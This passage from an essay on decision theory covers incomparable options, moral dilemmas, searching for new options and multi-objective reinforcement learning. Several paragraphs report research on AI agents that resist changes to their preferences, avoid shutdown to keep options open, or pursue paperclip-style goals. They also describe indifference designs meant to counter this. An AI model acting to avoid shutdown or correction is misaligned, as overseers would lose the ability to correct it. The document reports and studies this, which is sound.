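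If we represent an agent by several utility functions, we have to give up Negative Dominance. Suppose Clara could also have a steady job that scores 5.9 for money and security and 5.9 for satisfaction and freedom. She has a gap between this job and each of her careers, because each career is worth 5.6 on one of her extreme weights and 6.4 on the other. But a coin toss between the careers is worth 6 on every weight, so she must prefer the toss to the steady job.

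Francis and Gustafsson accept this kind of result. In their example, someone prefers a salary of $160,000 with 35 days of holiday to a coin toss between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. The toss is worse on average in both respects ($150,000 and 30 days), even if the person can't rank the sure package against either result. Francis and Gustafsson think Negative Dominance relies too much on overall rankings and too little on the reasons behind them.

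Lederman is less sure. If Mira keeps independence, she must prefer the game for some reason other than how she ranks its prizes, and he would like to know what that reason is. She could instead keep Negative Dominance and give up independence. Lederman shows that this is compatible with stochastic dominance and with valuing a gamble at its average whenever she can rank all its prizes. But he has no explanation for why independence would fail for someone who isn't averse to risk.

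### A lottery over two people's careers

Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, turn Negative Dominance into an argument that gaps don't exist in the value of outcomes. Suppose neither an artist's life nor a banker's is better, and they aren't equally good. A coin toss determines the careers of two people, Patricia and Paul:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | Patricia is an artist, Paul a banker | Patricia is a banker, Paul an artist |
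| Lottery 2 | Both are artists, and Patricia's life is slightly better | Both are bankers |

Both lotteries give each person an even chance of either career, but Patricia's life as an artist would be slightly better in Lottery 2, so that lottery is better for her and equally good for Paul. A principle that Tarsney and colleagues call Personal Good implies that Lottery 2 is better overall. Yet each of its outcomes differs from each outcome of Lottery 1 mainly in whether one person is an artist or a banker. If those lives are incomparable, the outcomes seem to be incomparable too, and Negative Dominance implies that Lottery 2 is not better.

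A defender of gaps must therefore reject Personal Good or Negative Dominance. Egalitarians may already reject Personal Good because it ignores ex post fairness, but that objection has nothing to do with gaps. Tarsney and colleagues think it more natural to replace Negative Dominance with a weaker principle. Under this principle, one lottery can be better than another only if, however we fill in the missing rankings, some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. Lottery 2 passes this test. If an artist's life is at least as good as a banker's, Lottery 2's heads outcome is better than either outcome of Lottery 1. If a banker's life is better, Lottery 2's tails outcome is better than either outcome of Lottery 1.

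Someone who believes that rational preferences are complete can keep all these principles, but must call Clara irrational if she can't rank her careers even when one comes with a small raise. Lederman considers his puzzle only weak evidence for completeness. If Mira knew that neither of two outcomes was better for her and that they weren't equally good, it is hard to see why she should form a preference. He also suggests that the value of gambles may be less orderly than the value of outcomes. We can rank bundles of dollar bills by counting them, even if we can't agree on how to rank bets that pay in dollars.

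## A parent forced to choose between two children: when to change the options

The agents so far have mostly had to choose from the options they were given. Sometimes an agent can instead find a new option that achieves both goals, as Nora might if the concert hall has a second ticket.

William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice* describes a mother who cannot change her options. At a Nazi concentration camp, a guard tells Sophie to choose which of her two children will die. If she refuses, both will die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* describes such cases as symmetrical, because Sophie's reason to save one child seems exactly as strong as her reason to save the other.

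Like Sophie, Helen may have to choose between her two children. Leo and Ida are asleep upstairs in a burning house. Helen can carry only one child at a time, and the stairs won't last for a second trip. She could carry one child out now, or first spend a minute looking for a ladder, which would let her bring both out through a window. If she doesn't find a ladder, she can still carry one child down the stairs.

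Helen and Sophie may have the same preferences. Each is indifferent between saving only one child and saving only the other, and each would much rather save both. But only Helen has time to look for a way to save both.

### Searching is also an option

Expected utility theory ranks the options on a menu, so it may seem unable to help an agent decide whether to look beyond the menu. But it can:

1. An option is anything the agent can choose to do now.
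2. Helen can choose to look for a ladder, which leads to a lottery between saving both children and saving one.
3. So looking for a ladder is already on her menu, and she can compare its expected utility with that of carrying one child out now.

Suppose that saving neither child has utility 0, saving one has utility 0.4 and saving both has utility 1. Helen has a 10 per cent chance of finding a ladder, and the extra minute of smoke costs 0.02 whether or not she finds one. Then

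EU(search) = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.02 = 0.44.

Carrying one child out now is worth 0.4, so she should search. If the chance of success is p and the cost is c, searching is better when

p × u(both) + (1 − p) × u(one) − c > u(one),

which simplifies to

c < p × (u(both) − u(one)).

For Helen, the right-hand side is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, so searching would be worthwhile even if the smoke did almost three times as much harm. The rescuer who needed only one witness would have no reason to look for a second boat, even if the search did no harm, because saving the second swimmer would add nothing.

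This condition does not depend on the tie between the children. If saving only Ida were worth 0.39 instead of 0.4, searching would still be worth 0.44, because Helen would save Leo if she found no ladder. She has a reason to search because her best current option is much worse than saving both.

### The danger of waiting

The fire might also cut off both children while Helen is looking. If the probability of this is q, then

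EU(search) = (1 − q) × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.4) − 0.02 = 0.46 × (1 − q) − 0.02.

This is greater than 0.4 only if q is less than 0.04/0.46, or about 8.7 per cent. With a 5 per cent danger, searching is worth 0.417, and with a 10 per cent danger it is worth 0.394. The limit depends heavily on how much the parent values saving one child:

| Utility of saving one | Searching with no danger | Highest acceptable chance of losing both |
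|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.35 | 13.5% |
| 0.4 | 0.44 | 8.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 5.5% |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.98 | Searching is never worthwhile |

The same calculation explains why Sophie's options are effectively fixed. Suppose pleading with the guard had a 1 per cent chance of saving both children, and its only drawback was the risk of provoking him into killing both. If Sophie had the same utilities as Helen, she should plead only if that risk was below about 1.5 per cent.

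Working all this out also takes time, and Helen can hardly do it in a burning house, so she would do better to decide in advance how long she would be willing to look.

She may also have several places to look. In 1979 the economist Martin Weitzman worked out the best order in which to search them. Each place has a reservation value z, which is how good her existing option must be for a search there to be only just worthwhile. If a search finds something worth 1 with probability p and otherwise finds nothing, z satisfies c = p × (1 − z), where c is the value given up by searching, so z = 1 − c/p. She should start with the highest reservation value and stop once she has an option at least as good as every remaining reservation value.

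| Where Helen could look | Chance of finding a ladder | Cost | Reservation value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garden shed | 10% | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| Neighbour's house | 30% | 0.09 | 0.70 |
| Passing cars | 2% | 0.015 | 0.25 |

The neighbour is three times as likely as the shed to have a ladder, but Helen should try the shed first because checking it takes so little time. Trying the shed and then, if necessary, the neighbour is worth 0.521, while the reverse order is worth 0.518. She shouldn't flag down passing cars, because she can already get 0.4 by saving one child. Weitzman's rule assumes that the existing option remains available during the search. If the fire might cut off the stairs, Helen has to include that danger in the calculation, which could change the best order.

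### Whether Sophie wrongs the child she doesn't save

If Sophie has no search for another option worth trying, utility theory permits her to save either child and rules out refusing to choose. Philosophers who deny that genuine moral dilemmas exist usually agree, because they hold that she has a single duty, to save one child or the other. Most people would accept this for someone who can save only one of two drowning strangers. Some philosophers find it less convincing for Sophie, because she hands the other child to a killer, which the rescuer does not do.

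A genuine dilemma would mean that Sophie does wrong whatever she does. Ignorance is not enough for this, as *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) points out. A parent who can't tell which child is more likely to survive the camp risks making the wrong choice, but one choice may still be right. Several philosophers have argued that genuine dilemmas are impossible:

1. Suppose Sophie ought to save the first child and also ought to save the second.
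2. If she ought to do each of two things, she ought to do both.
3. If she ought to do something, she can do it.
4. So she can save both children, which is false.

The philosophers Bernard Williams and Ruth Barcan Marcus defended dilemmas by rejecting step 2. Marcus compared duty with possibility, since two things can each be possible without being possible together. But rejecting step 2 doesn't answer another argument, which is stronger according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Saving the first child means not saving the second, so if Sophie ought to save the first, it seems to follow that she ought not to save the second. But she also ought to save the second, so the same act would be both required and forbidden.

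Williams and Marcus also appealed to how people feel after making such a choice. Sophie will feel guilty whichever child she saves, and we would think something was wrong with her if she didn't. If guilt is appropriate only for someone who has done wrong, she must have done wrong either way. In a master's thesis on this debate, Johnson explains that Williams thought conflicting duties were more like desires than beliefs. When two beliefs conflict, at least one is false and we should give it up, but a person can satisfy one of two conflicting desires and still have the other, as Nora will on either evening.

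Critics reply that the appeal to guilt assumes what it is supposed to prove. An army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg without enough anaesthetic will regret the pain she causes, but she does nothing wrong. One difference between guilt and regret is that someone who feels guilty believes she has done wrong. So insisting that Sophie should feel guilt, and not just terrible regret, assumes that she has done wrong. Apologies don't prove wrongdoing either. Someone who breaks a trivial promise in order to help a person in need should still make it up to whoever was expecting them.

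Even guilt may be understandable in a blameless person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Bill, a careful driver who kills a boy whose sled skids under his car. Bill isn't at fault, yet we would find it strange if he calmly said he had nothing to feel guilty about. Sophie's guilt therefore doesn't show that she did wrong. The gap of 0.6 between saving one child and saving both is enough to explain her regret.

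Cholbi (2016), in *The denial of moral dilemmas as a regulative ideal*, takes no position on whether genuine dilemmas exist. He argues that people deliberating about what to do have to assume there is an answer, much as scientists assume they can unify their theories. Someone who finds no answer has failed at something she was trying to do, which could explain why she reproaches herself. Assuming there is an answer gives Sophie a reason to keep thinking about which act is right, but it doesn't imply she can find a way to save both children.

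### Arranging life to avoid the choice

Marcus argued that moral principles can conflict without being inconsistent, contrary to what many philosophers had thought. On Marcus's definition, a set of rules is consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them in all circumstances. "Save Leo" and "save Ida" pass this test, because Helen could do both in a world without fires. As Johnson explains, Marcus concluded that we should try to arrange our lives so that fewer such conflicts arise, rather than revise our principles to remove them.

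McConnell (1988), in *Interpersonal Moral Conflicts*, objects that consistency is no use to someone who is already in a dilemma. His example is a defence lawyer who must keep her client's secrets but must also tell the court if the client commits perjury. She could fulfil both duties in a world where clients never lied under oath, but knowing this doesn't help her once her client has lied. McConnell is right about that lawyer, but Marcus's advice applies earlier. At their first meeting, the lawyer could tell the client what she will do if he lies in court.

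Helen could similarly keep a ladder upstairs. Suppose the chance of such a fire is 1 in 1,000, and a ladder in the bedroom would certainly save both children. Without it, she would search, which has an expected value of 0.44. The ladder is worth 0.001 × (1 − 0.44) = 0.00056, and she should buy it if the money and trouble matter less to her than that. She would have to buy it in advance and would probably never use it. Searching requires nothing of her unless there is a fire, but it saves both children only 10 per cent of the time.

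Marcus thought that people should use their guilt after one conflict to avoid the next. Her advice to avoid conflicts doesn't depend on guilt, since the ladder would be just as useful if Helen had reason only for regret. Philosophers who deny that dilemmas exist can therefore accept the advice.

However, people can also avoid conflicts by having fewer commitments. McConnell notes that a morality requiring only silence and celibacy might avoid conflicts between different people's duties. Helen would not face her dilemma if she had no children, but she would not want to avoid it that way. Marcus's advice is most useful when people create their own conflicts, for example by promising the same evening to two friends.

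### Finding options that nobody has offered

Keeney, whose work on measuring utilities helped with the blood bank, also argued that people should first list what they want to achieve and then create options that would achieve each item. They usually start with the options in front of them and ask which is best. Nora's friend asked her to score two evenings. If he had asked what she hoped to get from them, she might have said a long talk with her sister and a chance to hear this pianist play. She could then have asked whether the pianist was rehearsing that afternoon, or whether her sister would like to come to the concert.

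The method depends on knowing one's objectives, and people overlook many of them. In studies that Samuel Bond, Kurt Carlson and Keeney published in 2008, participants' first lists of objectives for a decision left out nearly half of those they later considered relevant. The missing objectives were about as important to them as the ones they had listed. Someone who overlooks an objective will probably also miss options they would think of only with that objective in mind.

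### Putting off a hard decision

According to the condition for searching, Helen's decision should depend on how good her best option is, not on how hard it is to choose between the children. Tversky and Shafir (1992), in *Choice under Conflict*, tested whether people behave this way. Shafir and colleagues (1993), in *Reason-Based Choice*, describe the experiments in detail.

In one experiment, participants first looked through a list of 12 bets. Some then chose between a 65 per cent chance of $15 and a 30 per cent chance of $35. For others, the second bet was a 65 per cent chance of $14, which is plainly worse than the first. Everyone could pay $1 to add a random bet from the list. A similar experiment used student apartments that differed in rent and distance from campus. On average, participants asked for another option 64 per cent of the time when the choice was hard and 40 per cent of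 the time when one option was plainly better.

An agent that maximises utility would not show this pattern. The best option in the easy choice was also available in the hard one, so the participants had at least as good an option to fall back on and no more to gain by searching. They had also seen the whole list, so they learned nothing new from the second bet about what else they might find.

In another experiment, students imagined a one-day sale of CD players:

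| Players on offer | Bought the Sony | Bought the other player | Waited |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good Sony | 66% | – | 34% |
| A good Sony and a good Aiwa | 27% | 27% | 46% |
| A good Sony and an inferior Aiwa | 73% | 3% | 24% |

Adding a good alternative made students more likely to leave without a player, just as a second good encyclopedia kept Thomas Schelling from buying either. Adding a bad one seemed to make them more likely to buy. Shafir and colleagues' explanation is that the inferior Aiwa gave students a reason they could cite for buying the Sony, while the good Aiwa took such a reason away.

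Researchers later reexamined the published data on these effects and ran 40 replications with 26,703 participants in total. They concluded that a reliable link between conflict and putting off a decision has yet to be shown. The importance of a decision may matter more. *Decision importance as a cue for deferral* reports seven experiments in which people put off important decisions more than unimportant ones, even when waiting cost money and had no material benefit. This held whether or not the options conflicted, except when one option was clearly the best. Importance can be a good reason to search for a better option, because the gap between u(both) and u(one) is larger when more is at stake, but it doesn't justify waiting when waiting can't produce one.

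People also seem to look for reasons when they have already scored two options equally. In a 1975 study by the psychologist Paul Slovic, participants compared gift packages of cash and coupons. One package might contain $20 in cash and $18 in coupons, and the other $32 in coupons and an unknown amount of cash. Participants filled in the amount that would make the two equally attractive. When they chose between the packages a week later, 88 per cent took the one that was better on whichever component they considered more important. If they had picked at random, about half would have done so. They may have used importance to break a real tie, or the amounts they filled in may not have reflected their preferences accurately. Adding a small bonus, like Clara's raise, to the package they turned down would help show whether the tie was real.

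The wording of a choice can also affect the answer. Shafir asked 170 participants to imagine deciding which of two divorced parents should have sole custody of a child. One parent was average in every respect. The other had a high income and a very close relationship with the child, but also had health problems and travelled a lot for work. When asked which parent should get custody, 64 per cent named the second parent, but when asked which should be denied it, 55 per cent named the same one. Shafir and colleagues suggest that people look for strengths when choosing and for weaknesses when rejecting. The guard makes Sophie decide which child will die, and she might answer differently if he asked which child should live, although the options would be the same.

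### Options the agent doesn't know about

Suppose Helen doesn't know there is a ladder behind her shed. She is physically able to walk to it, so in one sense she already has a way to save both children. In *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz (2020) asks which of the things an agent can do should count as options when we calculate expected utility.

He proposes that something is an option only if some decision available to the agent would bring it about. Without this condition, a hiker at a fork in the path might have "lift off into the sky" as an option, and decision theory might imply that she is irrational for not flying. The same condition excludes "save both children" from Helen's options if there is no ladder to find. If we included it, it would have utility 1 and she would seem irrational for doing anything else.

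Options must also leave out facts that the agent is unsure of. Schwarz imagines someone who finds a berry that is in fact a blueberry but, for all she knows, could be a poisonous tutsan berry. If "eat a blueberry" were one of her options, its expected utility would ignore the risk of poisoning, so her option is to eat a berry from this bush. Likewise, "fetch the ladder from behind the shed" assumes that a ladder is there, which Helen doesn't know. Her option is to look behind the shed, and its value depends on how likely she thinks she is to find a ladder.

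Schwarz also considers an agent who believes her options are A and B when they are really A and C. If B and C are both better than A, it seems wrong to require her to do B, which she can't do, or C, which she doesn't know she can do. Helen is in a similar position if it never occurs to her that a ladder might help. In that case she missed a better option, but we can't fairly accuse her of choosing badly from the options she knew about. We might still criticise her for not thinking about fires sooner.

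He suggests also requiring that options not overlap. If an agent can raise her left hand or her right hand, "raise a hand" should not be a third option. Similarly, "save a child" should not be one of Helen's options alongside "save Leo" and "save Ida", because she can do it only by saving one of them.

### Changing the preferences instead

Helen could also end her conflict by changing what she wants. Suppose a pill would make her stop caring about Ida. She would then carry Leo out of the house and be fully satisfied, so on her new scale saving only Leo would have utility 1. This may look better than the 0.44 she expects from searching.

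But Helen has to decide whether to take the pill while she still cares about Ida. Taking it leads to saving only Leo, which is worth 0.4 on her present scale, so she should search instead. The new 1 and the old 0.44 belong to different utility functions and can't be compared.

A more abstract puzzle has the same structure. An agent prefers A to C and C to B. It can take C now, or wait and then choose between A and B. If it waits, an angel will reverse its preferences before it chooses, so that it likes B best and A least. The agent can predict that it will then choose B, which it now considers the worst outcome, so it should take C. It can't justify waiting by arguing that an agent should maximise its utility and that its later utility is still its own, because the same reasoning would allow Helen to accept money for letting both children die, as long as she also took a pill that stopped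 her from minding.

Changing one's tastes can be reasonable. Someone who prefers apples to bananas only because apples taste better might take a pill that makes bananas taste better still. If she cares about enjoying her snack, her enjoyment is part of the outcome, and a delicious banana may be better than an ordinary apple. The pill changes what she enjoys but not how much she values enjoyment. Helen doesn't want to save Ida for the sake of a pleasant feeling, so a similar pill can't give her what she wants.

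An agent that evaluates changes in this way usually has a reason to prevent changes to its own preferences, which can be a problem for designers who need to correct an artificial agent. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) describes a design intended to avoid this problem. The agent maximises one utility function, u, until a change takes place, and then a different one, v. It gains no utility by blocking or encouraging the change, so it is indifferent to it. This holds only for the kinds of change that its designers have programmed it to accept. The designers have made the two options equally good for the agent, whereas the donkey's bales were equal from the start.

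### Resources that widen the menu

Anything that makes a search more likely to succeed is also valuable. If a torch doubled Helen's chance of finding a ladder, from 10 to 20 per cent, searching would be worth 0.50 instead of 0.44. The torch is worth 0.06 to her, although she doesn't want it for its own sake. Money, tools, time and helpful neighbours could all be valuable in the same way, even to parents with very different goals. An agent that already has everything it wants, and can't lose it, gains nothing from them.

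In 2021 the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a general result of this kind about agents that choose a series of actions to maximise a reward. In environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep more options available. For example, an agent that has been shut down can't reach any other outcome, so under most reward functions it is better to avoid shutdown. The result describes optimal behaviour across all possible reward functions, so it doesn't show which goals a real agent will have or how well it will pursue them.

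The philosopher Dmitri Gallow reached a narrower conclusion in his 2024 paper *Instrumental Divergence*. He asked what an agent would tend to choose if its desires were selected at random. He found that instrumental rationality favours choices that leave more choices open later, choices that leave less to chance, and choices that preserve the agent's desires. He found no similar tendency to acquire resources. A resource can be hard to obtain or useless for a particular goal, and gaining it may mean giving up other options. Helen's torch helps her look for a ladder in the dark, but if she needed five minutes to find the torch, both children might be dead before she began to look for the ladder.

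## A learning agent with two reward signals: how the combining rule decides what it does

The agents in Turner's result maximise a single reward, as is usual in reinforcement learning. Such an agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and gradually adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to collect more reward in total. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the agent receives a separate reward for each goal, so each policy earns a list of totals. The designer needs a rule for comparing these lists, and that rule can determine whether an agent with two equally valued goals pursues both or gives one up.

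Suppose Omar has a robot that looks after his tomatoes and his roses, which grow at opposite ends of his garden. The robot receives one reward for the tomatoes and another for the roses, and can learn one of three policies. Tending only the tomatoes earns (10, 0), meaning 10 for tomatoes and 0 for roses. Tending only the roses earns (0, 10). If the robot tends both, it spends much of its time travelling between them and earns (4, 4). Omar cares equally about the tomatoes and the roses, and would rather have a modest amount of both than lose either.

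### Why no weights select the compromise

Scalarisation turns several rewards into one number. The simplest kind, linear scalarisation, multiplies each reward by a weight and adds the results. With weights of 0.5 each, the three policies score 5, 5 and 4, so the robot never tends both beds and is indifferent between tending only one and tending only the other. Which bed it tends may depend on which one it tried first.

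Changing the weights doesn't make the robot tend both plants. If tomatoes have weight w and roses have weight 1 − w, tending only tomatoes scores 10w, tending only roses scores 10(1 − w), and tending both scores 4. At least one weight is 0.5 or more, so the better of the two single-plant policies always scores at least 5. As w rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the robot switches from tending only roses to tending only tomatoes.

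A graph with tomatoes on one axis and roses on the other shows why. The straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 10) passes through (5, 5), which is better than (4, 4) for both beds. A weighted sum gives any point on this line a score between those of its two ends, so at least one end scores as high as (5, 5) and therefore higher than (4, 4). If we add the policy of doing nothing, at (0, 0), the compromise lies inside the triangle formed by the other three points. This triangle is the convex hull of the policies, the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. A weighted sum with positive weights never selects a point inside it. If the beds were closer together and tending both earned (6, 6), that point would lie outside the triangle, and any w between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it.

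*Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that many current methods still depend on weighted sums, including some that look quite different. Weighted sums are attractive partly because designers can add up the rewards in advance and then use any ordinary learning algorithm. They work for someone whose values add up. For that person, the interaction term between the two goals is zero, and the compromise is worse because it earns 8 in total instead of 10. But Omar prefers the compromise, (4, 4), so a weighted sum is not his utility function.

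### Other rules for the same three policies

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) defines several alternative rules, including the minimum, strict priority and two kinds of threshold. The table applies these rules and the product rule to Omar's garden.

| Rule | Tomatoes only (10, 0) | Roses only (0, 10) | Both (4, 4) | Robot tends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 5 | 5 | 4 | Either bed alone |
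| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 4 | Both |
| Product | 0 | 0 | 16 | Both |
| Number of beds that reach 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Both |
| Number of beds that reach 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Either bed alone |
| Most roses, with at least 3 for tomatoes | 0 | Excluded | 4 | Both |
| Strict priority for tomatoes | First | Last | Second | Tomatoes alone |

Using the minimum assumes that no gain in the better bed can make up for a shortfall in the worse one. It ranks (10, 4) no higher than (4, 4), so Omar would have to be indifferent to six extra units of tomatoes. It also requires both rewards to use a common scale. The minimum ranks (4, 4) above (5, 2), but if the designer multiplied the rose rewards by ten, the pairs would become (4, 40) and (5, 20), and their order would reverse.

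With the product, extra tomatoes count as long as there are some roses, and multiplying one reward by ten doesn't change how the options rank. But the ranking does depend on where each scale's zero is. If the designer added 10 to every total, the extremes would each score 20 × 10 = 200 and the compromise 14 × 14 = 196, so the robot would go back to tending one bed. Negative rewards cause a worse problem, because two losses multiply to a positive number.

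Thresholds assume that some score is enough for each goal. If 3 is enough for each bed, the robot tends both. If Omar sets the threshold at 5, the robot abandons a bed because the compromise, at (4, 4), narrowly misses both targets. Strict priority doesn't represent a wish for both goals, since roses would matter only in exact ties, as poverty relief does for Huemer's donor.

A weighted sum can partly reproduce a priority order if the rewards have upper limits. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) trains search agents, which look up information to answer questions, using one reward for the answer and another for progress in finding the right material. Both rewards run from 0 to 1, and the second has a weight of 0.25, so a fully correct answer always outranks a completely wrong one. The order is not strict, however, because an answer reward of 0.6 with perfect retrieval gives a total of 0.85, which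 outranks an answer reward of 0.8 with no retrieval progress.

The retrieval bonus also helps by giving different scores to attempts at a question that have equally good answers. The agent learns by comparing the attempts with one another, so it would learn nothing from them if they all had the same score.

### A softer version of the minimum

Benjamin Smith, Robert Klassert and Roland Pihlakas proposed a compromise between adding rewards and looking only at the worst one, which they call soft maximin. Their main version transforms each total x and then adds the results, using

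f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is above 0,

f(x) = 1 − e^(−x) otherwise.

The logarithm makes each further gain count for less, and the exponential makes each further loss count for more. For Omar's robot, tending only the tomatoes or only the roses scores ln 11 + 0 = 2.40, and tending both scores 2 × ln 5 = 3.22, so the robot tends both. Unlike with the minimum, extra tomatoes still raise the score under this rule, since (10, 4) scores 4.01. A large enough crop could justify abandoning the roses, because (24, 0) scores ln 25, the same as (4, 4). But if neglected roses became diseased and earned −3, tending only the tomatoes would score about −16.7.

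The researchers tested the rule in four small simulated worlds, each with one reward for finishing a task quickly and another for avoiding side effects. In one, an agent delivers bottles and can carry two at once, but may then drop one and break it. In another, Sokoban, the quickest way past a box is to push it into a corner, where it can't be moved again. They compared soft maximin with equal weights and with a threshold rule that first keeps side effects to a set limit and then pursues the task. They judged the agents by a separate performance score hidden from them. Each cell gives the average score during 5,000 practice runs, followed by the score after training.

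| World | Soft maximin | Threshold rule | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 6.5 / 36.0 | 1.8 / 36.0 | 1.5 / 27.4 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 28.0 / 43.6 | 27.1 / 43.6 | 28.8 / 43.7 |
| Doors | 4.4 / 43.0 | 3.9 / 43.0 | −0.5 / 25.0 |
| Sokoban | −10.3 / 4.4 | 10.8 / 40.0 | −15.0 / −4.0 |

In three worlds, soft maximin did better than the threshold rule during training, and the two were equal by the end. The early advantage matters if an agent has to learn somewhere its mistakes do real damage. But in Sokoban, soft maximin did badly even after training. Multiplying the side-effect reward by ten raised its final score to 40, which suggests that the original penalty was too small. So although soft maximin doesn't need a threshold, its rewards still have to be on a suitable scale.

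Another test resembles Aristotle's man between food and drink. An agent moves among three squares. Each step on the food square adds 0.1 food and removes 0.09 drink, and each step on the drink square adds 0.02 drink and removes 0.018 food. The middle square removes a little of both. An agent that adds the two rewards gains 0.01 per step on the food square and 0.002 per step on the drink square, so it has no reason to alternate, however low its drink level falls. In the experiment, the agent with the additive rule settled on one resource. The soft maximin agent spent about 57 per cent of its time on the drink square, 11 per cent on the food square and the rest on the middle square.

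An older rule that uses the exponential formula for gains as well as losses also balanced food and drink. The two rules led to different behavior when the researchers added a square with gold. At the highest value of gold they tried, the soft maximin agent spent about 258 of the last 5,000 steps collecting it, while the agent with the older rule spent 40. The soft maximin agent got slightly less food and drink. The older rule gives an agent almost no reason to pursue a large gain once it has avoided losses.

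### Averaging before or after combining

The robot could also tend only one bed each summer, chosen by a coin toss. Over many summers it would average (5, 5), which is better than (4, 4) for both beds. But every summer Omar would have either no tomatoes or no roses. Whether this is an improvement depends on when the designer applies the combining rule.

Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, describe the two main criteria. Let G be the list of total rewards from one run, such as one summer, let u be the combining rule, and let E stand for the expected value. The scalarised expected return averages the rewards first and then combines them:

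SER = u(E[G]).

The expected scalarised return combines the rewards from each run first and then averages the results:

ESR = E[u(G)].

With the product as the combining rule, the two criteria disagree about the coin toss:

| Policy | Average rewards | SER | ESR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes only | (10, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Roses only | (0, 10) | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss each summer | (5, 5) | 25 | 0 |
| Both | (4, 4) | 16 | 16 |

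SER favours the coin toss and ESR favours tending both. The two criteria always agree for a weighted sum because, as *AETDICE* (2026) explains, a linear rule gives the same result whether it is applied before or after averaging.

Mertens and colleagues suggest SER when the same policy runs many times and only the average matters. For example, a company that processes many videos every day may care about its average speed and power consumption. They suggest ESR for a patient who will have a treatment only once, because a good average over many patients doesn't help one who has a bad result. Omar should use SER if he can store tomatoes and dried roses for the following years, and ESR if he wants fresh tomatoes and roses every summer.

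An agent that uses SER can strictly prefer a coin toss to either of its results, as the mother with one treat does. An agent that uses ESR can't, because it maximises expected utility. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as a limitation of ESR for designers who want varied behaviour.

The policy ESR favours also depends on the length of a run. Suppose Omar judges the robot over two summers and multiplies the two-year totals. Tending both beds each year earns (8, 8), with a product of 64. Tending the tomatoes one year and the roses the next earns (10, 10), with a product of 100, so ESR now favours alternating. Tossing a coin each year gives an expected product of only 50, because half the time the robot tends the same bed twice and the product is 0.

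The robot can alternate only if it remembers which bed it tended last summer. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) points out that when the combining rule is not linear, the best action may depend on how much of each reward the agent has already received, so some agents need their reward signals even after training. If Omar had scored the beds by hand during training and then stopped, such a robot could no longer tell which goal was behind.

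### When several timescales matter

Some problems involve harm on more than one timescale. Mertens and colleagues imagine a company with three workers and three daily tasks that expose them to a toxic substance. A large dose in one day is dangerous, and so is a moderate dose every day for a month. The researchers trained agents to assign the tasks over 30 days, using S-shaped utility functions with thresholds at doses of 25 per day and 400 per month.

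The agent trained with ESR rotated the workers and kept everyone's monthly dose near 400, although some daily doses were too high. The agent trained with SER rotated the two most experienced workers and gave the hardest task to the least experienced one, whose dose went far above the threshold. A third agent combined the rewards separately each day and mostly kept the workers on the tasks that suited their skills. When the researchers multiplied the daily, monthly and long-run utilities together, the agent gave the least experienced worker the hardest task even more often.

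Mertens and colleagues conclude that the company needs more workers or better protection. This is consistent with the arithmetic, since the most even schedule would still give each worker about 406 a month before random variation. But the combining rule also contributes to the sacrifice. It multiplies only across the three timescales and adds up the workers' utilities within each one. Harming one worker therefore lowers the score by at most a third of its maximum, and harming that worker further lowers it by almost nothing. To protect all three workers, a designer could multiply their utilities or use the lowest one. The researchers trained with only three random seeds and present the experiment as an illustration.

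### Whether a single reward is enough

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) hypothesise in *Reward is enough* that maximising reward is enough to produce all the abilities associated with intelligence. In one of their examples, an agent that earns a point for each round pebble might have to learn about tides, build tools and persuade people to help in order to collect as many as possible. They recognise that agents can have several objectives, but argue that a single number can represent a weighted combination of them. They regard methods for multiple objectives as solutions to special cases.

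Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply in *Scalar reward is not enough* that weighted combinations exclude some of the best compromises, as they do in Omar's garden, and that no single number can represent a strict order of priority. They also argue that a method that works for lists of rewards of any length is more general, because a single reward is just a list with one entry.

Their other arguments are more practical. An agent that learns about each reward separately can adapt when its user's priorities change. If Omar sold his roses, a robot that had learned only from a combined score might have to start learning again, while one that had learned several policies from separate rewards could switch to another policy at once. Separate rewards also make it easier to explain what an agent gave up and why. Vamplew and colleagues find the pebble example alarming because it resembles a thought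 experiment in which a superintelligent machine uses up the world's resources to make paperclips. They argue that including safety among an agent's objectives would reduce this risk, though they accept this wouldn't guarantee control over a superhuman system. The example of the sacrificed worker shows that separate rewards are not enough if the combining rule allows a large loss on one of them.

Skalse and Abate made the mathematical objection precise for rewards that are a single number (scalar) and depend only on the current state and action (Markovian). They prove that if such a reward ranks all policies in the same order as a multi-objective rule, then some weighted sum of the separate rewards does too. Except in degenerate cases, no such reward can reproduce the minimum, strict priority or either of the threshold rules.

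The coin toss shows why the minimum is impossible in Omar's garden:

1. Skalse and Abate apply the rule to average rewards, as SER does. The minimum is therefore 0 for each extreme and 5 for a coin toss between them.
2. Under a single reward, the value of a coin toss is halfway between the values of the two policies it might select.
3. So a single reward can't rank the toss above both extremes, but the minimum does.

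A single reward could still make the robot tend both beds. Skalse and Abate point out that any deterministic policy that doesn't change over time is optimal under some Markovian reward. For example, Omar could give the robot a point each time it did what the compromise policy requires. They ask for a reward that ranks all policies correctly, including imperfect ones, because learning agents often fail to find the best policy. Under Omar's reward, a robot that nearly balanced the beds might score the same as one that let both die.

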